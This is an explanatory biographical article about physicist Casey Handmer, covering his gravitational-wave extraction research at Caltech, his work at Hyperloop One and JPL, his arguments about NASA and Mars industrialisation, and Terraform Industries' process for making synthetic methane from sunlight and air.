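# Casey Handmer: from gravitational-wave physics to Terraform Industries

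## What did Casey Handmer work on as a physicist?

Casey Handmer is an Australian-born physicist and entrepreneur who runs Terraform Industries, which he founded in late 2021 to make fuel from sunlight and air. He studied physics and mathematics at the University of Sydney, arrived in California on 14 September 2010, and received a PhD from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2015. He then worked at Hyperloop One, a start-up developing high-speed transport in tubes, and at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He also writes a widely read blog on space, solar power and the electricity that artificial intelligence needs. His doctoral research concerned gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that colliding black holes produce. He worked on how to extract them reliably from computer simulations.

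### Sydney and Caltech

At Sydney, Handmer became involved with the university's optics group, and a short Sloan Film Summit biography lists publications in optics and relativity. He credits the group with teaching him how to analyse complex problems, and says he still uses the physics he learned there almost every week.

At Caltech he worked first under Christian Ott and, from 2013, under Yanbei Chen. He defended his thesis on 14 May 2015, though its title page is dated 2016 (Handmer, *Gauge Invariant Spectral Cauchy Characteristic Extraction of Gravitational Waves in Computational General Relativity*). Three papers form its core. He wrote the first with Béla Szilágyi, a Caltech colleague, and the other two with Szilágyi and Jeffrey Winicour of the University of Pittsburgh, whose group had built the standard code for Cauchy characteristic extraction in the 1990s.

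The thesis opens by detailing who did what. Handmer claims the two main mathematical devices as his own, along with most of the code, which runs to about 20,000 lines of C++. Szilágyi taught him the existing software and wrote several of the parts that connect to it. Winicour developed the new mathematics for extracting the gravitational wave.

### Why detectors need simulated waves

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) is designed to detect distortions that Handmer compares to the whole Earth shrinking by less than the width of a proton, a few hundred times a second. Noise easily hides such a small signal, so physicists use matched filtering. They take the waveform they expect, slide it along the data, and at each position multiply the two and add up the results. Noise mostly cancels in the sum, while a signal of the right shape accumulates.

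The method only works if astronomers know the shape beforehand. The shape depends on seven numbers, which give the ratio of the two masses and the size and direction of each black hole's spin. The thesis sets a goal of a catalogue of more than a thousand waveforms. Accuracy also matters after detection, because errors in the catalogue bias the masses and spins that astronomers infer from a signal (Barkett, Moxon and colleagues, 2019, *Spectral Cauchy-characteristic extraction of the gravitational wave news function*). For merging black holes, the only way to get a waveform from first principles is to solve Einstein's equations on a computer, and the faster approximate models are calibrated against those solutions.

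### The wave is at infinity and the computer is not

Handmer's group used the Spectral Einstein Code (SpEC), which could simulate a merger in weeks on a supercomputer. Such a code starts from a snapshot of space at one moment and computes each later snapshot from the one before, which relativists call a Cauchy evolution. The simulation covers a limited region around the black holes, but general relativity rigorously defines the outgoing wave only infinitely far away, at future null infinity, where outgoing light rays end up.

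Measuring the wave near the edge of the simulated region is simple, but the coordinates distort the result. General relativity leaves the choice of coordinates (the "gauge") open, but a simulation cannot use a grid that floats freely, because the grid would fall into the black holes. SpEC therefore adjusts its grid continually in response to local conditions. The passing waves shake the grid, so the measured waveform includes the shaking. Handmer compares this to sailors in a storm, who tend to overestimate the height of the waves.

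Researchers usually address this by extrapolation. They measure the wave on several spheres at increasing distances, fit a curve in 1/r, and take its limit as r becomes infinite. But grid motion affects the measurement on each sphere by an unknown amount, so it affects the extrapolated wave too.

Compressing all of space into a finite grid fails for a different reason. An outgoing wave has infinitely many crests between its source and infinity, and the compression packs them so closely near the outer edge that no grid can resolve them.

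### Extraction, step by step

Cauchy-characteristic extraction gets round this by changing what counts as a "moment". It runs as follows.

1. During the ordinary simulation, record the geometry of spacetime on a sphere surrounding the black holes. Followed through time, the sphere traces out a tube, the "worldtube".
2. Outside the tube, slice spacetime along outgoing light rays instead of into snapshots. A crest travelling outward at the speed of light stays on a single slice, so the wave no longer oscillates endlessly along the slice and the crowding disappears.
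3. Rescale the radius r. With R the radius of the worldtube, the new coordinate is

`x = r / (R + r)`

The worldtube is at x = 1/2. A point 99 times as far out is at x = 0.99, and infinity is at x = 1, an ordinary grid point.

4. Solve Einstein's full equations from the tube outward. On light-ray slices they fall into a convenient order. A quantity J describes how far the spheres around the source are from round. Given J everywhere on one slice, four more quantities follow one after another, each by an integral along the radius, and together they yield the rate at which J changes. That gives J on the next slice.
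5. At x = 1, convert the result to the coordinates of a distant observer in free fall, and read off the wave.

The last step is essential because the coordinates at infinity are still based on the shaking grid at the tube. The light-ray method cannot entirely replace the ordinary simulation, because close to the black holes gravity bends the rays until they cross, and the coordinates break down.

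What comes out at the end has several forms. Handmer, Szilágyi and Winicour (2016), in *Spectral Cauchy Characteristic Extraction of strain, news and gravitational radiation flux*, define the strain h, the stretching and squeezing that LIGO measures, through the way outgoing light rays shear as they reach infinity:

`h = ½ Q^A Q^B ∇_A n_B`

Here n is the direction of the outgoing rays and Q is a pair of perpendicular axes on the sphere, packed into one complex number so that h holds both polarisations of the wave. With u as the time on the distant observer's clock, the rest follows by differentiation:

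`N = ∂h/∂u,  Ψ = ∂N/∂u = ∂²h/∂u²,  energy flux = |N|²`

N is the "news function", a name that goes back to Hermann Bondi's work in the 1960s, and Ψ is a component of the curvature of spacetime. (Other papers put different constant factors in front of h and N.) The news is safer to compare between codes than h, because h still depends on how one lines up the observers' clocks in different directions. Weighting |N|² by direction gives the momentum that the waves carry away, which can be enough to kick the merged black hole out of the centre of its galaxy. Earlier work had converted only the news to the observer's coordinates. The 2016 paper converted the whole geometry near infinity, which opened the way to computing the loss of angular momentum as well.

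### What the spectral method changed

Winicour's group had already implemented all five steps in the Pitt null code, which uses finite differences, storing values at grid points and computing outward one small cell at a time. SpEC uses spectral methods, which represent a smooth function as a sum of standard curves (here Chebyshev polynomials along the radius and spherical harmonics around the sphere). Calculus on those curves is nearly exact, so a dozen radial points can replace a hundred or more, and the code can integrate from the tube to infinity in one operation. Spectral methods work best on smooth functions, and the space outside the tube contains only smooth waves.

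There was a reason nobody had simply switched methods. Some terms in the equations become infinite at x = 1, and a spectral integral needs a function that is finite everywhere. Handmer and Szilágyi (2014), in *Spectral Characteristic Evolution*, dealt with this by sorting the right-hand side according to how badly it diverges. For one of the four intermediate quantities, Q, the equation reads

`d(r²Q)/dx = A + B/(1−x) + C/(1−x)² + D/(1−x)³`

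Integrating the worst term by parts gives

`∫ D/(1−x)³ dx = (D/2)/(1−x)² − ∫ (D′/2)/(1−x)² dx`

The first piece on the right still diverges, but only as fast as r², so dividing by r² to recover Q gives a finite result. The second piece is one degree less divergent than before and is added to the C term, where the same step can be repeated. After enough repetitions, the remaining integral is finite all the way to infinity. The method requires derivatives of up to fourth order, which Handmer calls inadvisable with finite differences but which a spectral code can handle.

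The equation for the rate of change of J was also difficult to solve, because the unknown appears on both sides. Multiplying through by an integrating factor, the exponential of ∫a, solves an ordinary equation of the form y′ + ay = b. Here the unknown is a complex number and its complex conjugate also appears, so Handmer split it into real and imaginary parts, and the factor a became a two-by-two matrix. Matrices at different radii do not commute (the order of multiplication matters), so the simple exponential is wrong. A series called the Magnus expansion corrects it. Three terms of the series were enough, because the matrix entries are only about a thousandth in practical cases.

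### Faster, and how accurate?

Handmer and Szilágyi tested the new code against the Pitt code on a demanding case in which two black holes with a mass ratio of three and tilted spins complete 26 orbits before merging. The simulation ran for 7,509 M, where M is the total mass, which relativists use as a unit of both time and distance. For black holes totalling 60 solar masses, M is about 89 kilometres or 0.3 milliseconds, so the run would cover a little over two seconds. *Gauge Invariant Spectral Cauchy Characteristic Extraction* (Handmer, Szilágyi and Winicour, 2015) contains a second comparison, which used a head-on collision and included the conversion to the observer's coordinates.

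| Test | Resolution | Pitt code, CPU hours | Spectral code, CPU hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 orbits | low | 2,688 | 12 | 224 |
| 26 orbits | medium | 5,760 | 31 | 186 |
| 26 orbits | high | 6,912 | 52 | 133 |
| Head-on | low | 173 | 0.7 | 247 |
| Head-on | medium | 274 | 1.9 | 144 |
| Head-on | high | 374 | 3.1 | 121 |

The thesis gives the speedup as a factor of 200, which is fair as a round number, though at the highest resolutions it was closer to 120 or 130. In the 26-orbit test, the two authors chose resolutions that gave similar errors, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy. They estimated errors of about 0.4% in amplitude and 0.002 in phase at the peak of the wave. The Pitt runs gradually stopped converging after about 5,000 M, while the spectral runs kept converging to the end.

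Handmer and colleagues also used the head-on test to check the effect of the shaking grid. They simulated the same collision with two coordinate choices, then extracted the wave with both codes at three resolutions and three worldtube radii, for 36 runs in all. If extraction works, both choices should give the same waveform, and on their plots the waveforms from the two choices lie on top of each other.

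However, the two codes differed from each other by more than their estimated errors when the worldtube was very close in, at 30 M. Handmer and colleagues attributed most of this gap to the Pitt code, which has to interpolate its starting data near the tube. They had some evidence for this, since the gap shrank to the level of numerical error by 100 M, and even at 30 M the codes agreed much better on the time derivative of the news, which is less sensitive to how each code sets up its observers. Because the new code took its equations from the Pitt code, agreement between them is good evidence that Handmer programmed those equations correctly, but weaker evidence that what the two codes share is itself correct.

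### Who built on it

Barkett and colleagues at Caltech later checked the spectral code more independently by running it against a series of analytic tests. They also improved the integration along the light-ray slices and reworked how the code handles the distant observer's coordinates. The Pitt code was publicly available, but it needed thousands of CPU hours for a typical merger, which Barkett and colleagues thought was likely one reason most groups did not use the method at all.

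*The SpECTRE Cauchy-characteristic evolution system for rapid, precise waveform extraction* (Moxon, Scheel and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuller rebuild. SpECTRE is an open-source successor to SpEC, and its extraction module can also run alone on data from other groups' simulations. Moxon and colleagues credit the SpEC module as the first spectral implementation of the method. Handmer's integration by parts produces logarithms of (1−x), which have to cancel at infinity for the solution to stay smooth. The older coordinates could generate additional logarithms with no physical meaning, which spoil the rapid convergence that justifies a spectral method. SpECTRE avoids these by correcting the angular coordinates during the evolution instead of at the end. It also computes all five numbers that describe the curvature of empty spacetime, while the SpEC papers had used one.

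### The day of the first detection

LIGO first detected a gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, which was also Handmer's last day at Caltech, five years to the day after he arrived in California. The wave came from two black holes of about 30 solar masses each, and the announcement followed in February 2016, as the physicist Sean Carroll recalls in *Kip Thorne on Gravitational Waves, Time Travel, and Interstellar*.

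An interviewer once told Handmer that his computational work had been used in the first detection of gravitational waves, but he did not think so. The published record supports him. His 2016 paper cites the detection as other people's work and mentions no contribution to it. In 2021, Moxon and colleagues still described extrapolation as the most widely used way to get waveforms out of simulations, and judged existing waveforms precise enough for the detectors of the day. They expected better extraction to matter for the next generation of detectors, such as the planned Einstein Telescope and the space-based LISA, which would be sensitive enough to reveal errors hidden by LIGO's noise.

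By then Handmer had long since left the field. He had lost interest early on in becoming a professor, and his thesis mentions two side projects unrelated to black holes. One examined the danger to satellites if a captured asteroid broke up in orbit around the Moon. The other used genetic algorithms, which improve a design by repeated variation and selection, to lay out high-speed transport networks. Route optimisation was also part of his next job, at Hyperloop One.

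## What did he do at Hyperloop One and NASA, and what did he argue about Mars?

Handmer left academia for Hyperloop One. Besides route optimisation, he worked there on levitation and propulsion, according to the Sloan Film Summit biography. In a hyperloop, pods would run through a tube that holds almost no air. Elon Musk's Hyperloop Alpha design specified pods for 28 people and a pressure of 100 pascals, about a thousandth of sea-level pressure, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Hyperloop*. In Hyperloop One's version, magnets hold the pod clear of the track, and a linear motor, in effect an electric motor laid flat along the route, drives it forward. With so little friction and drag, the pod could approach the speed of sound.

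In *How to Industrialize Mars*, an August 2018 talk to the Mars Society, Handmer called himself Hyperloop One's levitation engineer and said he had recently moved to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). According to TBPN Digest's *Terraform Industries' Casey Handmer on why solar beats nuclear* (2025), he spent about four years at JPL and quit around autumn 2021. That puts his time at Hyperloop One between late 2015 and roughly 2017.

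Hyperloop One tested its magnetic levitation in 2016 and had a full-scale test track by April 2017, though the track was straight and only 500 metres long. Fortune (2017) described levitation as perhaps the easiest part of the idea. In 2022 the company cut half its staff and turned to freight, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Startups’ Hyperloop dreams still distant, almost 10 years after Elon Musk paper* (2023). *Once buzzy startup Hyperloop One to shutter* (McBride, 2023) reported in December 2023 that the company was closing.

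### Why the hyperloop failed, in his account

In October 2025 Handmer said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, that Hyperloop One's engineers had basically solved the problems they knew about, including levitation and the vacuum, but could not overcome the problem of terrain. A fast vehicle cannot turn sharply enough to follow the ground, so a national network would have to run through tunnels for almost its whole length.

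He gave no figures for this, but the formula for motion in a circle shows the size of the problem. A vehicle at speed v whose passengers will tolerate a sideways acceleration a needs a curve of radius

`r = v² / a`

At 300 m/s, a turn with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², about a tenth of gravity, has a radius of 90 km. A train at 300 km/h needs a radius of about 7 km for the same acceleration.

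Banking the curve helps because it turns part of the sideways push into a push down into the seat. Musk's plan also allowed 4.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration after banking, according to *Loopy Ideas Are Fine, If You're an Entrepreneur* (2013) on the transport blog Pedestrian Observations. That reduces the radius to 18 km, if passengers will tolerate a sideways force half as strong as gravity.

Banking doesn't help with hills, though. To climb a height h and level out, the tube must curve upward and then back, which takes a distance of about 2√(hr). If r is 90 km, a climb of 100 metres takes 6 km. Wherever the ground rises faster than that, the builders need a tunnel or a viaduct.

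Handmer's second argument was that buying and flying Boeing 737s for the price of California's high-speed railway, supposedly more than $100 billion, would move more people, faster, than a hyperloop. He has elsewhere priced a new 737 at $50–100 million, usually without engines, so the money would buy roughly one or two thousand airframes, not counting engines, fuel or crews. This argument is weaker than his first, about terrain, because it uses the price of a railway, and nobody has built a long hyperloop whose price could be used instead.

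### Four years at JPL

JPL, which Caltech manages for NASA, specialises in robots for deep space. In 2018 Handmer worked there on GPS instruments. Air bends and delays a GPS signal that grazes the atmosphere, so scientists can use a receiver in orbit to infer the temperature and humidity along the signal's path. He also worked on problems for other groups, and described one of these problems to the writer Patrick McKenzie in 2024 (McKenzie, in *Energy economics and rocket science with Casey Handmer*).

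When a cosmic ray strikes the Moon, it can set off a radio pulse below the surface. The pulse bends as it leaves the rock, and an antenna in orbit may pick it up. Handmer's colleagues wanted to know which part of the sky the particle had come from. The usual rule for bending is Snell's law, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, with both angles measured from the perpendicular to the surface. On uneven ground, the perpendicular changes direction from spot to spot, so the angles soon become unmanageable.

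Handmer worked backwards. He started from everything the antenna could see, traced those rays down to the Moon, and followed them through the surface and out to the sky. He also replaced the angles with vectors. In its standard vector form, Snell's law gives the new direction t of a ray that arrives in direction d at a surface with perpendicular N:

`t = μd + (μc − √(1 − μ²(1 − c²))) N,  where μ = n₁/n₂ and c = −N·d`

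A cross product of neighbouring points on the terrain gives N, and a computer can then process all the rays and their polarisations in one large matrix operation. He recalled that the code, which stayed at JPL, ran in under a second and located the source about twice as precisely as the team had thought possible.

It also got him into trouble. JPL staff charge their hours to project accounts, usually in blocks of three months or more. His supervisor had found him six months of funding for the lunar problem, and when Handmer finished early, the supervisor had to find him another project. Handmer took this as a sign that JPL didn't much value what he did best, and decided to look for something else. By his count he received five formal reprimands in four years, and he thinks there should have been more.

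This is one side of the story, and Handmer admits that he was difficult to work with. McKenzie, who had been given much the same talk as a young engineer at a Japanese company, pointed out that the accounts exist to stop staff from spending public money on projects that nobody authorised. Handmer also praised JPL warmly. He said it takes ideas from a sketch to a launch in six years, which no other space agency could do even in eight or nine. He had come to see its procedures as scar tissue from failed missions, but he complained that JPL had no working method for removing a procedure that was no longer useful.

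### What he would change at NASA

Handmer wants JPL to build spacecraft in series. The laboratory now assembles a team, builds one exquisite rover and disbands the team, and the scientist in charge often retires soon after launch. Handmer would send a rover at every Mars launch window, roughly every two years. An instrument that wasn't ready would fly on the next rover, so a delay would no longer end a career. Engineers could also improve the design with each rover.

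Handmer (2025) extended the argument in *Palladium* magazine to Starship, the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing. JPL's engineers tracked the mass of the Perseverance rover's parts to a tenth of a gram, and the one-tonne machine cost over $2 billion. He expects Starship to deliver 100 tonnes to Mars for less than $100 million, and asks what purpose such weight-saving would then serve. Cheap launch would remove one major reason for the expense and make a failure easier to afford, though it would not by itself make instruments cheap or remove the need for testing. When he wrote, Starship had flown only seven full test flights and had yet to launch a payload.

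He is harshest about the Space Launch System (SLS), NASA's own Moon rocket. In *NASA Is Worth Saving* (Handmer, 2025), he wrote that NASA had spent $100 billion and 20 years on a rocket that "cannot even reach the Moon". His case rests on delta-v, the total change of speed that a rocket can produce. A capsule needs 9.0 km/s to reach low Earth orbit, 3.1 to set off for the Moon, 0.8 to enter a low orbit there and 0.8 to start home:

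`9.0 + 3.1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 13.7 km/s`

He credits SLS and its Orion capsule with 12.3 km/s at most. The 1.4 km/s shortfall is large because the ship would have to carry the fuel for it all the way. For an engine like Orion's, with an exhaust speed of about 3.1 km/s, the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of e^(1.4/3.1), or 1.57, so the ship would have to start the extra manoeuvre 57% heavier than it finished.

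So the budget supports only the claim that SLS cannot put Orion into *low* lunar orbit and bring it back, which is narrower than his headline. On the rocket's first flight, in 2022, an uncrewed Orion entered a distant orbit around the Moon and returned to Earth. NASA's plan avoids the shortfall by having Orion meet a separately launched lander in a high orbit. Handmer thinks this hides the fault instead of fixing it, and he is right that the rocket's weakness shaped the plan.

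Many others share his criticism of SLS's cost. Scientific American's *The Next President Should End the ‘Senate’ Launch System Rocket* put the cost of the first launch at $5.7 billion. But in July 2025, spending bills in both houses of Congress rejected a White House plan to retire SLS after two more flights, according to Ars Technica's *Lawmakers writing NASA’s budget want a cheaper upper stage* (2025). According to The Space Review, the space community could see reusable rockets winning, but SLS, Orion and the planned Gateway station still employed thousands of dedicated people. By April 2026, SLS had carried the Artemis missions into orbit, and critics were still attacking its price, Fortune (2026) reported.

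NASA policy has since moved some way towards Handmer's views. He wrote his essay after the White House withdrew Jared Isaacman's nomination to run the agency. Isaacman later got the job and turned NASA towards a base on the Moon's surface and heavier use of commercial companies.

Handmer thinks NASA's waste of talent is worse than its waste of money. He recalls JPL recruiters who left good applicants waiting for weeks, and colleagues who did almost nothing but whom nobody could dismiss. He did not want mass redundancies, and wrote that he would rather move the SLS engineers to better projects and pay them more. Instead, about 4,000 people, over a fifth of NASA's staff, left within six months in 2025, according to *4,000 gone* (Stahl, 2025). One of them, the former deputy chief scientist David Draper, called NASA perhaps the greatest organisation humans have ever devised. Departures on that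 scale include able staff as well as idle ones, and Handmer had warned that an organisation declines when its good people find it easiest to leave.

### Two books about Mars

Handmer wrote about Mars as a hobby throughout these years. He timed *How To Get To Earth From Mars* (2016) to come out before SpaceX presented its Mars rocket that September. Its subtitle, *Solving The Hard Part First*, refers to the return journey. By his later figures, Starship would land on Mars with empty tanks and need 1,200 tonnes of propellant to get back, which would take twelve cargo flights of 100 tonnes each. Oxygen makes up 80% of that mass, and settlers could extract it from the carbon dioxide in the Martian air, reducing the cargo flights to three. If they also made methane from carbon dioxide and water, they would need none. Terraform Industries does similar chemistry on Earth.

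The second book, *How To Industrialize Mars* (Handmer, 2018), asks how a base could become a city able to survive indefinitely without help from Earth, which Handmer calls autarky. A thousand skilled people with a good workshop could make any one thing, given time, but an autarkic city must make everything it needs, including computer chips, at least as fast as it wears out. Until then, a Mars base is like an Antarctic station, where everyone would eventually die if the supply ships stopped.

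Labour is the scarcest resource in his scheme. He guesses that each person on Mars would cost $10 million a year in life support and other equipment during the first decade, so any job that can be done on Earth should be. Machines should need perhaps a hundredth of the usual maintenance, and crews should replace broken parts instead of repairing them. Local production would start with heavy, simple goods such as oxygen, water and plastics. Computers would wait until nearly the end, because they weigh little and are very hard to make. He puts people last on the list of things to produce locally, because even a fast-growing population takes about 20 years to double through births. The city would grow by immigration instead.

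He does not expect robots to do all the work. Every task has a cheapest mix of human and machine work. Scarce labour pushes that mix towards machines, but he thinks full automation would require a factory that can copy itself.

Midway through its growth, the city faces "a dangerous decade or three" when it is too big to evacuate and too small to survive alone. In his talk he put this stage at roughly 1,000 to 100,000 people. He wants the city to grow quickly mainly because slow growth would leave more people exposed for longer.

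### Why a million people?

Handmer based his figure of a million people on a comparison of countries. He listed the most populous ones and marked those able to make nearly all advanced technology themselves. Only six qualified, one of them doubtfully. The smallest was South Korea, which has 51 million people and industrial neighbours to rely on. Iran, North Korea and Cuba have strong reasons to be self-sufficient but have not managed it.

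The comparison is suggestive but rough, because those three countries are also poor or under sanctions, so their failure does not isolate the effect of size. The list also points to tens or hundreds of millions of people, not one million. Handmer accounts for the difference by assuming that each Martian will be about a hundred times as productive as a worker in an industrial country today, and he concedes that the figure involves "some hand waving". In *Palladium* he equated a hundredfold gain with all the progress since the start of the Industrial Revolution, but in his 2018 talk he estimated that industrial countries produce only 30 to 60 times as much as pre-industrial ones.

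His timetable has an arithmetical slip. He writes that 100 people, doubling every 26 months, would take about 40 years to reach a million. That growth is ten-thousandfold, and

`log₂(10,000) = 13.3 doublings;  13.3 × 26 months = 346 months ≈ 29 years`

The likely explanation comes in a later chapter, where he treats a doubling every 26 months as "very roughly" a factor of ten per decade. Four factors of ten then make 40 years. In fact that rate gives a factor of about 25 per decade, and growing tenfold in ten years means doubling only every three. He gave other estimates the same year:

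| Basis | Time to a million people |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 26 months from 100 people | 29 years |
| Tenfold growth each decade from 100 people | 40 years |
| His simulation of rocket production, starting with 10 people | 23 years |
| His talk to the Mars Society | 50–100 years |

The simulation is fastest because its population reaches about 10,000 in the first decade, far more quickly than it would by doubling. It also has the first crew landing in 2027.

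Another slip makes the task look harder than it is. Handmer allows 1.5 megawatts per person, mostly to make rocket fuel, and calculates that this takes 36,000 square metres of solar panels. He then describes the solar farm for the first 100 people as a square six kilometres on a side. The correct area is 3.6 square kilometres, a square 1.9 km on a side, which is a tenth of the area he describes.

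By 2025 he had worked out a shipping schedule for the growth plan. A tanker would take off about once an hour, and ten tankers would fill one cargo ship in orbit. Over the two years between launch windows, some 2,000 loaded ships would collect there and leave together. At 100 tonnes each they would carry 200,000 tonnes, so the million tonnes he wants on Mars would take five windows, or about eleven years at full rate. He calls this capacity necessary but not sufficient, because it would not by itself produce the hundredfold rise in productivity.

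### Zubrin and the Weinersmiths

Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society, who wrote *The Case for Mars*, also thinks that industrial independence would take millions of people. By Handmer's account, Zubrin expects it to take centuries, with pioneers living off the land and trading with Earth for what they cannot make. Handmer objects that a homestead cannot make a compressor, and that small, scattered settlements would lose the benefits of specialised labour and stay dependent on Earth throughout. The two men disagree mainly about how long a settlement can safely rely on supply ships.

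Kelly and Zach Weinersmith doubt that anyone should go to Mars soon. In *A City on Mars* (2023), they stress that little is known about pregnancy and childhood in low gravity, or about sealed ecosystems that must keep people alive for years. They would do that research first and send a large group of settlers later. In his book, Handmer leaves childbirth until after the city is self-sufficient, arguing that it must be easier to solve than copying all of industry. He may be right about the relative difficulty, but the order is risky. A city that cannot raise children still depends on Earth for its people, so it fails his own test of self-sufficiency, and under his plan the settlers might not discover the problem until there were a million of them.

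## How does Terraform Industries make fuel from sunlight and air, and how far has it got?

Handmer's plan for getting home from Mars relied on making methane there from carbon dioxide and water. The same chemistry works on Earth, but it takes so much energy that hardly anyone had pursued it. According to *The Magical Methane Machine*, Core Memory's profile of his company, Handmer thought the companies building such equipment had missed how cheap solar power had become. They spent heavily on efficient machines to save electricity, even though capital was now scarcer than energy. He also wanted to mass-produce small, standard machines in a factory, because a billion-dollar plant might be obsolete by the time it opened.

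In 2021 the investors Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and the Stripe co-founders Patrick and John Collison gave Handmer $100,000. They were backing him, not yet the idea. Working in his garage with plastic bottles, a hobbyist's kiln and a bag of aquarium sand, he tested his hunch that the process could be made radically cheaper. In Terraform Industries' *How Terraform navigated the idea maze* (2024), he wrote that he founded the company in November 2021. Seed funding of $5 million later paid for a move to a building in Burbank, near Los Angeles. By November 2025 the company had about 20 employees and had spent more than half of the $37 million it had raised.

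In CleanTechnica's *Interview With Terraform Founder Casey Handmer* (2022), Handmer said his one regret was not starting in 2020, when everything he needed was already available. Robert Zubrin, whose book had interested him in Mars as a boy, told him synthetic fuels were a waste of time.

### Lime, water and a catalyst

The Terraformer captures carbon dioxide, splits water to get hydrogen, and combines the two gases. Capture depends on lime. Quicklime (calcium oxide) reacts with carbon dioxide very slowly, so Terraform first adds water to make slaked lime, and forms that into flakes. Fans blow air over the flakes, which gradually turn into limestone. An electric furnace, the calciner, then heats the limestone to about 900 °C or more, which drives off the carbon dioxide and leaves quicklime for the next round:

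`CaO + H₂O → Ca(OH)₂`

`Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O`

`CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂`

The chemistry is old, but the material is hard to handle. Dawson James, who leads the company's capture team, explains in *Doing It The Hard Way* (2026) that lime tends to crumble into powder and blow away. The lime flakes have to hold together, let air through and still react quickly, which restricts both the humidity and the temperature. Several approaches had failed before James arrived, and the team later gave up on the cyclone-fed "flash" calciner that other industries use.

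The electrolyser has to supply four molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of methane. In the reactor, at about 400 °C and over a nickel catalyst, the gases undergo the Sabatier reaction:

`CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O`

This gives off a lot of heat, and less of the gas turns into methane as the temperature rises. Terraform first used two reactor stages with a cooler between them, and in 2026 replaced them with a single reactor that recirculates the gas. The process recovers half the water at the end and uses up the rest, about 43 litres per million BTU of gas. The company has advertised for an engineer to lead work on desalination, and Handmer talks of later Terraformers that would desalinate water and make fertiliser.

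The blogger pkkim, in *Fuel from air*, estimated the electricity each step needs. The figures are in kilojoules per mole of methane (16 grams).

| Step | Electricity, kJ |
|---|---|
| Blowing air over the lime | 50 |
| Heating the limestone | 250 |
| Splitting water | 2,200 |
| Running the reactor | 120 |
| Total | about 2,600 |

Burning a mole of methane releases 890 kJ, so about 34% of the electrical energy ends up in the fuel. Handmer's figure in 2024 was 30–35%. The agreement is only a partial check, because pkkim took the electrolyser's 50% efficiency from Terraform. Solar panels turn roughly a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so Handmer estimates that about 6% of the sunlight's energy ends up in the fuel.

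### Why waste so much electricity?

Most of the loss happens in the electrolyser, and Handmer chose it deliberately. Leaving out interest and repairs, a kilogram of hydrogen costs

`E × (p + C / H)`

where E is the electricity per kilogram, p the price of a kilowatt-hour, C the electrolyser's capital cost per kilowatt, and H the number of full-power hours over which the owner recovers that cost. Solar panels deliver the equivalent of full power for about a quarter of the time, so H is about 11,000 in five years and 22,000 in ten.

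Terraform's long-term target is an electrolyser that costs $20 per kilowatt, about the price of a kettle, and uses 79 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen. With power at 1 cent per kWh and a five-year payback, its hydrogen would cost $0.93 per kilogram. A more efficient design that costs $250 per kilowatt and uses 50 kWh per kilogram would produce hydrogen at $1.07, even with ten years to pay it back. The two costs are equal when power is about 1.5 cents per kWh, and above that the efficient design's hydrogen is cheaper.

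A critic who blogs as Klaasnotfound argued that an efficient electrolyser would make about two and a half times as much hydrogen over its life, at the same cost per kilogram. ckalitin (2026), in *Terraform Industries Electrolyzer Economics Modelling*, replied that the cost per kilogram already includes the solar panels, so the extra output is no advantage in itself. The arithmetic is right, though ckalitin was about to start an internship at Terraform. Klaasnotfound still has a point about investment, because the solar array costs far more than the electrolyser and an efficient machine needs a smaller array. But ckalitin found almost no working electrolyser that beat the trade-off between price and efficiency that Handmer had drawn in 2023. The $250 and $20 machines are both projections.

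Cheap equipment also suits off-grid solar, because leaving it idle at night wastes little money. Panels and electrolysers both work on direct current, so Terraform can do without inverters, transformers and a grid connection. It also leaves out the motors that turn panels towards the sun. In *The Path To 1 ¢/kWh Solar Costs for Terraform Industries*, ckalitin (2026) estimates that these savings together remove about half the cost of a standard solar farm.

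### From the first gas to the desert

On 27 March 2024 Terraform Industries commissioned a demonstrator that contained all three parts and made methane from air and electricity, according to its announcement, *Terraform makes carbon neutral natural gas* (2024). The machine was about the size of two shipping containers, according to Kowatek's *Terraform Industries converts electricity and air into synthetic natural gas*, and the company sold gas from it to utilities. Handmer put the cost of its hydrogen at $2.50 a kilogram, according to Freethink's *This startup is making natural gas from sunlight, water, and air*.

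The full-size machine, the Mark One, has taken much longer. Handmer was already forecasting a full-scale system in 2024. In an interview on 11 November 2025, he said it was weeks away, according to TBPN Digest's summary.

Core Memory had a reporter in Burbank that month. The team wanted to run all three parts together continuously by the day before Thanksgiving. On 14 November the reactor's output was 6% methane against a target of 97%, and heavy rain was keeping the calciner about 200 °C below its working temperature. The team missed the deadline. On 8 December two electrolyser stacks exploded, apparently after a short circuit, and threw pieces of plastic onto the roof next door. Nobody was hurt.

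Handmer said the schedule had slipped by a factor of two or three, which he considered good for hardware. The company scrapped the bolted stacks and began welding the plastic cells together, which cut the cost of the hardware by three-quarters. It also built a new calciner. By late April 2026 the reactor was making methane every time the team switched it on, though it used hydrogen and carbon dioxide from tanks. Terraform was selling some of the methane in bottles, at more than a hundred times the price of pipeline gas, and had begun to make methanol.

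By then it also had a site in the Mojave Desert, at Rosamond, California. Handmer named it Muroc, after the airfield where Chuck Yeager first flew faster than sound. In March he announced the groundbreaking and the start of full-scale integration in Burbank, according to TBPN Digest's *Terraform Industries breaks ground on desert test site* (2026). Terraform had broken ground 53 days after buying the land, although people had told Handmer that permits alone would take four years. Matt Weickert, who led the project, credits persistence in *How Terraform built the cheapest solar in North America* (2026). He applied for several permits in parallel and drove some 2,500 miles to visit officials and contractors.

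Weickert had less luck with the permit for a battery. One of the company's systems could not yet run on direct current and needed a large battery to supply it, so the Terraformer did not yet run entirely on power straight from the solar panels. Local fire officials had had trouble with big batteries before, and Weickert calls the permit his most difficult failure on the project.

In Terraform Industries' *Terraform 2026 Update* (2026), published on 21 October, Handmer reported these results:

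| Part | What ran at Muroc | Company's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 1.8 MW, live from early July | $0.70 per watt, 1.6 cents/kWh |
| Carbon dioxide | a calciner heated with about 30 kW of solar power | over 99% pure, under $200 a tonne |
| Hydrogen | an electrolyser stack wired to the array | over 99.9% pure, under $2 a kilogram |
| Methanol | off-grid production | none given here |

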